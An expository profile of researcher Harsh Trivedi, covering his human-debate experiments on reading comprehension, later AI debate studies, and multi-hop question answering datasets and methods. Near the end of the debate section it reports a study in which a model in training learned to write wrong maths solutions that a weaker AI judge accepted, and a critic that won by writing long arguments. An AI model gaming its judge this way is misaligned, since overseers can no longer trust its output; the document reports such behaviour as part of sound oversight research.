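# Harsh Trivedi: research on debate, multi-step question answering and AI agents

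## Career and collaborators

Harsh Trivedi is a natural language processing researcher. Trivedi did doctoral work with Niranjan Balasubramanian at Stony Brook University and has since published from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle.

Readers interested in AI safety are most likely to come across Trivedi's name on two papers from 2022, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues) and a sequel later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Both tested a proposal for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two sides argue for competing answers, and a judge who has not read the full source picks one. The arguments did not help the judges in either experiment. The debate papers are a small part of Trivedi's output.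 Most of the rest concerns whether a system that answers a question correctly has done the reasoning the question calls for or has found a way around it.

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict words, which lets it write text or answer questions. Question answering is the task of replying to a question in ordinary language, often with a passage to draw on. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Crowdworkers are people who do small paid jobs online, and they produce much of the field's data. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), for example, paid 24 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 90 cents for each question they wrote for the *MoNaCo* benchmark.

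### Stony Brook and the Ai2 collaboration

Trivedi's work on question answering dates back to at least 2018, when a conference paper on the subject appeared. The bibliography site csauthors.net also lists papers from 2011 to 2016 under the same name, on subjects as distant as vehicle networks, and some of these may be by someone else.

Balasubramanian co-wrote ten of the twelve papers, dated 2019 to 2024, on *Harsh Trivedi*, Trivedi's author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of the field's conferences. Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal of Ai2 are also co-authors on six of those ten. In *Tushar Research CV 2026*, Khot (2026) describes building benchmarks for multi-hop reasoning as a senior research scientist at Ai2 from 2019 to 2022, and advising interns and outside collaborators on hard multi-hop questions. A multi-hop question takes two or more linked facts to answer, with each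 step after the first depending on an earlier one.

The first paper from this collaboration was *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2019). It built on models that other researchers had trained on large collections of sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. In principle, question answering reduces to testing whether a text entails an answer. But a multi-hop question draws on several sentences at once, and a model trained on pairs has no obvious way to combine them. The paper introduced Multee, a system that used an entailment model in two modules. One identified the important sentences, so that distracting ones counted for less, and the other used those weights to combine the evidence. On two multi-hop datasets, MultiRC and OpenBookQA, Multee outperformed both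 question-answering models trained only on the target data and OpenAI's transformer models of the time.

Multee was an attempt to build a better question-answering system. From 2020, Trivedi, Balasubramanian, Khot and Sabharwal mostly studied what existing systems were doing, which led to the MuSiQue dataset and the IRCoT method. In 2024, they and five others published AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that act over several steps, for instance by writing and running code.

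During the same years Trivedi worked with Qingqing Cao, Aruna Balasubramanian and Niranjan Balasubramanian on how much computation language models need. The models were transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. A question-answering transformer usually takes in the question and the passage as one string. With a question of q tokens and a passage of p tokens, each layer makes about (q + p)² comparisons, and must make them all again for the next question, even if it is about the same passage.

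Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *DeFormer*, found that the lower layers do not need to compare the question with the passage. Their design processes the two separately in those layers, which takes about q² + p² comparisons per layer for a question of length q and a passage of length p. The larger saving comes from processing the passage in advance. Because this work no longer depends on the question, a system can do it once and store the result. Only the upper layers process both texts together. DeFormer versions of two standard models, BERT and XLNet, ran over 4.3 times faster. Training the altered models by distillation, in which they learn to imitate the originals, kept the loss of accuracy to about 1%.

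A language model's energy use is harder to measure than its speed. Software meters of the time gave poor readings because they did not account for how energy consumption interacts with the way a model executes. *IrEne* (Cao, Lal and colleagues, 2021) represents a model as a tree, with the whole network at the root, its modules beneath, and elementary machine-learning operations at the leaves. It predicts the energy use of each operation from the operation's general features and detailed measurements of resource use during the run, then combines these predictions to estimate the energy use of each module and finally the whole model. Its error across several transformers was under 7%, compared with more than 50% for earlier energy models. Engineers can also use the tree to find a network's energy bottlenecks, and a companion tool, IrEne-viz, made the breakdown available online.

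The abstract of Trivedi's thesis, *Evaluation, Datasets and Models for Reliable Multi-Step Reasoning*, leaves out the efficiency work and begins with the problems in work on multi-step tasks. Datasets contain accidental patterns that let a model guess well without reasoning, and tasks with more steps offer more ways to skip some. Models trained on such data learn these shortcuts and then do badly on unfamiliar material. Language models that write out their reasoning without special training often make up facts when a question requires factual knowledge.

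The thesis abstract then describes five projects. DiRe measures how much models skip steps, MuSiQue is a dataset that makes skipping harder, and TeaBReaC is training data with the same purpose. IRCoT has a model look up text as it reasons, and AppWorld applies the same concern to agents. None of the five is about debate, and Trivedi's 2022 debate experiments grew out of a separate collaboration.

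Stony Brook University's event notice, *PhD Thesis Defense* (2025), scheduled Trivedi's defence for 27 February 2025. The notice does not show that Trivedi received the degree, but by August 2025 Trivedi was publishing from Ai2.

### The link with New York University

Trivedi also collaborated separately with Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU). Two of Trivedi's papers in the ACL Anthology are with Bowman, and they are the only two listed there without Balasubramanian. One is the single-turn debate paper, and the other, from a year earlier, is about crowdworkers.

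Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?*, with Trivedi as third author, started from a gap in the field's habits. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Researchers relied on crowdworkers for their datasets and had proposed various ways of getting better work out of them, yet had paid little attention to which of these were effective. The authors ran a randomised trial. They assigned crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions under one of four protocols:

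- a baseline, with none of the extra measures;
- a protocol that asked writers to explain their questions as well;
- an iterative protocol, in which workers had training and then went through rounds of writing, feedback and qualification, with experts as the assessors;
- the same kind of iterative protocol, with other crowdworkers as the assessors.

The study aimed for questions that models find hard but people can answer. A question that people also get wrong is of little use, since it may simply be a bad question. One of the study's measures was therefore the human–model gap, the difference between how well people and a model do on a set of questions.

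Training combined with expert feedback produced questions that were more challenging on several measures. Asking for explanations did not make the questions harder by itself, and rounds of feedback did not work when crowdworkers supplied the judgments. Ambiguity is least likely to explain a model's failure on questions where the human answers agreed unanimously. On those questions, the human–model gap was on average twice as large with training and expert feedback as under the baseline protocol. Expert time is expensive, however, and the trial found no cheap replacement for it.

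The result about explanations concerns only their use in making question writers work harder. The debate papers took up the separate issue of whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. The trial still matters to the debate work, because if human writers argue carelessly, a finding that their arguments fail to help shows little about debate. Bowman's group had already studied how to get demanding written work from hired people before it hired people to argue. Nikita Nangia, first author of the crowdsourcing study, also co-wrote the single-turn paper.

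None of this amounts to a post at NYU. Both debate papers give Trivedi's affiliation as Stony Brook.

### Work at Ai2

Some outdated web pages still describe Trivedi as a PhD student. Stony Brook University's *Harsh Trivedi* (2024), a profile dated 29 September 2024, lists Trivedi under "PhD Students", and the short biography on Underline's *Harsh Trivedi*, a page of recorded conference talks, describes Trivedi as a PhD candidate.

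MoNaCo, a paper from August 2025, lists Trivedi at Ai2. It lists his co-authors Sabharwal and Khot there too, with a footnote saying that Khot did the work while at the institute. The lead author, Tomer Wolfson, was at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper's benchmark consists of 1,315 questions that someone might want answered but that would take a person a very long time to answer. One asks whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Answering it takes evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages, compared with an average of 43.3 pages per question across the benchmark.

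No single crowdworker could reasonably answer such a question, so Wolfson and colleagues divided the work. Skilled workers broke each question into steps, using a notation Trivedi had already worked with for TeaBReaC. Software turned the steps into simple questions, and ten workers answered about 90,000 of them. The software then combined their answers into a final one. The quality control resembled the methods that had succeeded in the 2021 trial, with qualification rounds, continuing feedback and expert review. One of the authors read every question and breakdown, and the authors corrected 14% of the breakdowns.

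OpenAI's o3 did best of the 15 language models in the 2025 tests, with an F1 score of 61.2. F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. o3 got a perfect score on 38.7% of the questions. Finding the evidence was only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B scored only 59 even when the researchers gave them all the relevant text. All of these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

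Also in 2025, Trivedi was one of eight editors of the proceedings of the first Workshop on AI and Scientific Discovery. Khot was another.

Trivedi's name then appears on two large Ai2 projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that Ai2 first released in November 2025, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike many developers, who publish only a finished model, the Olmo team also published the training data, the code and the intermediate versions so that outsiders could study how the model developed. Trivedi is one of the paper's more than sixty authors and is listed with an Ai2 affiliation, but he is not among the thirty or so whom the team marks as core contributors.

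The second project, from April 2026, is closer to Trivedi's own subject. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) built agents that use websites the way a person does. The model gets an instruction and a screenshot, writes a brief thought, and chooses an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling. It then gets a new screenshot and repeats the process. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version completed 78.2% of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. With four attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 94.7%.

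This differs from AppWorld, where agents write code that operates apps through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another. Gupta and colleagues cite AppWorld as an example of the API approach, which they think works well where the interfaces exist and are known beforehand but is less general than operating a browser directly. Their assessment is not evidence of Trivedi's own view of AppWorld, since the statement of contributions credits Trivedi and two others only with having been "involved in discussions related to training and evaluation". The latest evidence of Trivedi's present post dates from April 2026, when MolmoWeb gave the Ai2 affiliation but no job title.

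## Do short debates help a human judge?

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a debate game. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

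In their example of choosing a holiday, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide without knowing everything about both places, by following one line of objection and reply until neither side can add anything that would change the verdict.

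Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. They model the judge as a procedure H that can only run fast checks. A single adviser can persuade H that the answer to a question q is yes by finding evidence x that passes the check (∃x H(q, x)). Problems of this kind form the class NP. With an opponent, the first speaker needs an x that passes the check whatever reply y the opponent gives (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can lead the same weak judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

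Suppose one side states how many prime numbers lie below a huge number, and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent names that half, the first side splits it again, and they repeat this until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

Human judges are not fast checking procedures and real debaters are not perfect, so Irving and colleagues treat the usefulness of debate as an empirical question. The practical argument runs as follows:

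1. The judge cannot check the answer directly.
2. An opponent can expose a false case in a way that the judge can follow. Irving and colleagues' version is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".
3. So a judge who hears both sides should do better than a judge who hears neither.

Trivedi was a joint first author of both 2022 experiments. The researchers deliberately limited what the judges knew by giving them too little time to read, then tested whether opponents could expose a false case well enough to help the judges. People stood in for AI systems and wrote the arguments. The researchers always assigned one side a wrong answer, so every judge faced one misleading case, whereas in the 2018 game both sides may defend the same answer.

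### One argument per side

Both experiments use questions from a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and people who had read the whole passage wrote the multiple-choice questions. Readers with no time limit got about 90% right, while readers in a hurry could answer only half the questions. Skimming or searching for a keyword is therefore often not enough, and reading time can stand in for expertise.

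For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A writer argued for one of the two in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations from the story as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since a wrong answer is harder to defend. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

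The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question with the full story on screen. They worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with the snippets for both answers, and the story with the snippets and the arguments. Judges rotated through the conditions but never saw the same question in more than one condition.

A wrong option counted as tempting if hurried readers had often chosen it, or if careful readers had named it the best decoy. About half the questions met both criteria. The percentages of correct answers were:

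| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on the questions that met both criteria, and adding arguments then lowered it by 1.6 points. Snippets alone also did best in the other two groups.

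This is a demanding comparison because the baseline already includes the evidence. Debaters in the 2018 proposal would also choose what to show the judge. Judges with the whole package beat judges with the story alone, 71.7% to 68.0%, but only the writers' choice of quotations helped, not what they wrote about them.

Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with a separate pilot group, and accuracy hardly changed. The small gain from extra time came mostly in the story-only condition. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, the median judge with arguments submitted an answer after 57 seconds. Judges may still need more than two minutes to take in two arguments, but a twenty-minute limit would let them read the story, and the experiment depends on their not knowing it.

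The judges were also paying attention. The researchers mixed in trick questions that any attentive judge should get right, and the median judge got 88.9% of them. Judges who relied on the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, so distrust of the arguments does not explain the result. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 51 had used the arguments and 21 had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither group.

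Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose a side for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

Parrish and colleagues themselves raised a more basic objection, that each writer worked without seeing the opposing argument and so could not expose its flaws. In the formal game, the opponent chooses a reply after seeing the first player's answer, and the power of debate comes from that order. A null result from two independent arguments is therefore weak evidence about whether lies are hard to defend under attack.

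### Adding counter-arguments

For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reused the earlier arguments and hired freelance writers to attack them. The main text gives the number of writers as 10, but the appendix gives it as 12. A 2022 safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper. NeurIPS lists it as a poster and mentions no best paper award.

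The counter-arguments were decent. Team members rated a sample from one to ten, and those for correct answers averaged 7.9, while those for wrong answers averaged 7.1. About nine in ten directly addressed the argument they were meant to attack. Poor writing is therefore unlikely to explain what followed.

The researchers recruited 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They gave one answer after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the snippets without any arguments. There was no story-only condition this time, so the experiment again measured only what the arguments added to the snippets.

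Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with three levels of confidence for each answer and a middle position for abstaining. Abstaining earned a bonus of $0.15. Moving the slider one notch paid $0.30 if the answer was right and cost $0.05 if it was wrong, so a judge who was 60% sure could expect 0.6 × $0.30 − 0.4 × $0.05 = $0.16, one cent more than for abstaining. Full confidence won or lost $0.60, so the same judge could expect only $0.12 from it.

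Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers therefore changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only if a judge was at least about 75% sure. The table shows the results under both bonus schemes, in per cent. The last column excludes abstentions.

| Judgment and incentive to abstain | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
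|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, weak | No | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81 |
| First, weak | Yes | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78 |
| First, strong | No | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82 |
| First, strong | Yes | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82 |
| Second, weak | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81 |
| Second, weak | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 78 |
| Second, strong | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83 |
| Second, strong | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 83 |

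The last column is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers given. For the first judgment under the weak incentive, that is 74.8 ÷ (74.8 + 17.1), or about 81%, without arguments, and 72.8 ÷ (72.8 + 20.4), or about 78%, with them. Under the strong incentive, the gap disappears.

Parrish and colleagues checked these differences with an analysis of variance, which tests whether results differ between conditions by more than chance. With abstentions left out, the arguments, the counter-arguments and the incentive had no significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. The three-point drop under the weak incentive is therefore weak evidence that arguments reduce accuracy.

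The study had only 16 judges, and the statistics reported for one test suggest that it used data from only 13. A sample that small could miss a modest benefit, but no cell in the table shows any sign of one.

Some of the questions may have been a poor fit for debate. Reading the arguments, the researchers found many questions where one answer was plainly false and the writer defending it had to twist facts or lie. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both sides could make a fair case and an opponent had no lie to expose. The researchers suspected that these questions made the setting especially hard for debate. But people who read the stories with plenty of time mostly agree on the answers, so a good enough argument should in principle be able to convey what they saw.

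### What debate researchers made of it

Samuel Bowman, the senior author at NYU, posted the single-turn result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) called it "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. Bowman thought single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, and people under a time limit are not that careful. After the two-turn result, Bowman was "still broadly optimistic about debate", but not for this task or under these limits on time and discussion. Trivedi did not sign the post.

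Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments, replied that similar trials on long texts had raised doubts that debate would work robustly on them. Human debaters often could not explain why they thought a passage implied something, because the impression came as much from style and word choice as from quotable sentences. Evidence could also be spread across many quotations that each proved little. But Barnes guessed that the problem in the NYU experiment was instead that one turn does not go deep enough.

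Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, welcomed the dataset and the negative result as a foundation for work on more sophisticated protocols. He strongly suspected that debates over several turns could handle these questions, and said that a failure there would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning. The two-turn result is not quite that failure, because each side made only one counter-argument and Christiano had allowed that the debates might have to become "pretty complicated".

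### Why later debates came out differently

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result on the same dataset. Bowman, but not Trivedi, was a co-author. The 19 participants, most of them from NYU's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could see only the parts of the story that debaters chose to quote. They could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

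Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added the consultancy condition partway through collecting the data. When the expert was GPT-4, a model now long out of date, accuracy was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

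Michael and colleagues point to three differences from the 2022 studies. Their debates had no fixed end, their judges could ask questions, and their judges had no access to the story.

Length alone looks like a weak explanation, although the debates averaged only 2.7 rounds. In the single-turn trials of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the rebuttals from debates between AI systems and saw no measurable change. An open-ended debate may still discourage lying because the opponent might always get another turn, but neither experiment tested this.

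Letting the judge ask questions does not seem to make a decisive difference either. In preliminary tests with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from it, and they report that Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024. Human judges may make better use of questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The remaining difference, the hidden story, seems the best explanation. Michael's judges started with almost no information and put their initial odds close to even. The 2022 judges could search the text and already had quotations from both sides, and they were right about three times in four before reading any arguments. Two studies from 2024 fit this pattern. Khan and colleagues hid the source from the judge and found that debate between AI systems helped. Kenton and colleagues ran a wider set of tasks, many with nothing hidden, and got mixed results. Elasky and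 colleagues infer that some of the gain in hidden-text debates comes from bringing evidence to the judge rather than helping the judge assess it.

The choice of baseline matters as much. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with one-sided advice. They did not test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, the condition that did best in the 2022 single-turn experiment. Their consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than their debaters did, but in 52% of the consultancy errors the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent helps by supplying what the other side leaves out. Judges in the 2022 comparison condition already had both sides' quotations, so the 2022 and 2023 results do not contradict each other.

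Consultancy may also be too easy for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not endorse is an artificially weak baseline.

Two more recent studies avoid that problem by also comparing human judges' answers with their own earlier ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Sceptics of the scientific consensus gained about as much as those who accepted it.

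In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After a debate of three turns per side, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. Because accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, part of the rise could come from judges merely losing faith in a wrong belief. When the researchers pooled the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In this study too, the judges had no source text to consult, which fits the hidden-evidence explanation.

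Results with AI judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's judgments from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The study by Elasky and colleagues helps test the hidden-evidence explanation because its judges saw the whole problem, in code or logic, along with the proposed answer. Debate still beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on an F1 measure of how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish that debate generally needs both conditions. If it does, and the same is true for people, the 2022 judges were unlikely to benefit, because they didn't have time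 to check claims about a 5,000-word story.

All of these experiments except the 2024 self-play study use debate to help a judge with individual questions. The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model in training learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its real accuracy fell after an early peak. Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers.

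However, the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it won almost every exchange by writing long arguments, which benefited from a stronger form of the bias towards length that the human judges had shown in 2022.

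## Right answers without the reasoning: multi-hop questions

In Trivedi's work with Balasubramanian, Khot and Sabharwal, the researchers know the right answer but are unsure how a model reached it, whereas the judges in the debate experiments could not tell which answer was right.

A multi-hop question can be drawn as a set of simpler questions, with an arrow from one to another when the second needs the first one's answer. The answer to the last simpler question is also the answer to the multi-hop question.

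*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from HotpotQA, a popular earlier dataset that supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the necessary facts. The question is, in effect, which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A careful reader would find out who wrote that book (Kurt Vonnegut) and then look for his novel. But the paragraphs mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find that person and return the title without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If the question leaves out the word "satirical" and the paragraphs offer three candidates, the model has to identify the author to answer it.

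Disconnected reasoning means reaching the right answer to a multi-hop question without linking the facts it is meant to require. It differs from recalling a memorized answer because the model finds the answer in the text. Some cases fall in between. If a model has memorized that Vonnegut wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* and looks up only the novel, it links both facts but takes just one from the text.

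### Hiding one fact at a time

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) turned this definition into a test called the DiRe probe. The test divides the facts that a question needs into two groups and runs the model twice, each time with one group missing. It then keeps the answer with the higher confidence score. If that answer is right, the model did not need to link the two groups.

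Two facts can be divided into two groups in only one way. For n facts there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, so three facts give three divisions and four facts give seven. Success on any one of these divisions counts as disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. It could get the other 54.4 without seeing the facts together. A much simpler, older network got about as many points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's apparent progress over it was in disconnected reasoning. To check the probe, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not combine facts. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should if the probe works.

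Success on the probe shows that the model didn't need the link between the facts, but the model may still have used it when given both. The probe also unfairly penalises a model that already knows one of the missing facts, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. This was a modest concern with a small model in 2020, but it is serious now that models know far more.

The same paper offered a partial remedy, a stricter version of HotpotQA in which the model must also judge whether the paragraphs contain enough information. One question is which country became independent when the cold war started, and the answer is India, in 1947. If the fact about the cold war is missing, nothing ties India's date to the question, so a model that links facts should judge the information insufficient. A model that only looks for a country gaining independence will still answer "India". Models earned credit only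 if they judged every version of a question correctly. Under this rule, the score XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning, even after training for it, fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Building MuSiQue

Altering an existing dataset can only improve it so far, so the same four researchers built a new one from the bottom up. They wanted to control each link because a model can sometimes do better by guessing than by working through every step. If a model answers each step correctly with probability p, it gets through k steps with probability pᵏ. If it can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, that probability doesn't depend on the number of steps. At p = 0.8, a model that takes all four steps succeeds about 41% of the time, so a guess that is right half the time is the better strategy. A good dataset therefore needs r to be lower than pᵏ.

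Trivedi and colleagues built theirs in eight stages:

1. **Collect simple questions.** They took single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia and dropped those for which none of five trained models could produce even part of the answer, since these were likely to contain mistakes.
2. **Find pairs that link.** Two questions can form a pair if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) links to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
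3. **Remove pairs that do not need the link.** They blanked out the linking name, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and gave this to trained models along with the right paragraph and nine others. If the models could still find the answer, the pair had to go. So did pairs whose opening question the models could answer with no paragraph at all. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.
4. **Build longer chains.** They joined the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops. Some are straight chains, while in others two branches meet.
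5. **Separate training from testing.** No simple question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the validation or test sets.
6. **Add distractors.** Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, of which two to four are necessary. The distractors come from the pool of paragraphs that answer other simple questions, so they look like the real evidence.
7. **Write the final question.** Seventeen crowdworkers checked the links and turned each chain into one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They rejected about 8% of the links.
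8. **Add unanswerable twins.** Each question has a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. The model has to tell the two apart.

MuSiQue has 24,814 answerable questions, and twice as many questions in total when their unanswerable twins are counted. People scored 78.0 F1 on a sample and the best model scored 49.8, a gap three times as wide as on earlier datasets. The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop dataset. The third column shows results for a model that chose one paragraph and answered from that alone. The last column shows results for a strong model trained to answer without seeing all the facts together.

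| Dataset | People | One-paragraph model | Disconnected reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.5 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 83.2 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| MuSiQue | 78.0 | 32.0 | 37.8 |

The one-paragraph model scored more than 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, but MuSiQue still allowed shortcuts. A model with the same design as the one in the last column scored only 47.3 even with all the facts available, so disconnected reasoning could still achieve most of that score.

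The researchers also rebuilt the dataset with individual stages missing. Without the filter in stage 3, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split instead of stage 5, it reached 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. Overlap between training and test material therefore inflated scores even more than weak links did.

Adding the unanswerable twins made the task harder still. When models also had to recognise which questions had an answer, the one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

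*Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea for training. Its dataset, TeaBReaC, pairs real questions with invented passages designed so that a model can't easily skip a step. If the question is how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter, the passage also includes Edward's touchdowns in other quarters and other players' touchdowns in the first. It also includes enough information to answer a nearly identical question about another player and quarter, with a different answer. TeaBReaC has 525,000 questions covering about 900 patterns of reasoning. Training models on it before the target data raised scores by up to 13 F1 points across four datasets, and by about 20 points for one model on questions with five or more steps.

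### Searching between sentences

MuSiQue gives the model its paragraphs, but in ordinary use a model often has to find them. Multi-hop questions make that difficult because the words to search for may not be in the question. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and searching for it finds Wikipedia text that does not name the country. The model first has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, then search for Mack Rides to learn that the company is German. One search with the original question is unlikely to find the page about Mack Rides.

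Their method, IRCoT, alternates between searching and reasoning. It uses a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer:

1. Search with the question and keep the top few paragraphs.
2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs and its reasoning so far, and keep only the next sentence it writes.
3. If that sentence states an answer, or the model has reached the limit of eight steps, go to step 5.
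4. Search with the new sentence, add the results to the collection (up to 15 paragraphs in all) and return to step 2.
5. Give the whole collection to the model and have it answer the question afresh.

Skipping the final step and taking the answer straight from the loop lowered GPT-3's F1 score on MuSiQue by five points, even though the model has usually stated an answer by then.

The abstract reports gains with GPT-3 of up to 21 points in retrieval and up to 15 in answers across four datasets, compared with a single search. Retrieval is measured by recall, the percentage of the necessary paragraphs that the search found. The detailed GPT-3 results differ slightly from the abstract's figures.

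| Dataset | Gain in retrieval | Gain in answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | None |

The 15-point gain in answers came from Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller open model. On IIRC, GPT-3 did about as well with no search, probably because its training data already covered much of the material. Compared with a single search, IRCoT also reduced made-up facts. In a hand-checked sample of 40 questions per dataset, the number of reasoning chains with a factual error fell by half on HotpotQA and by 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

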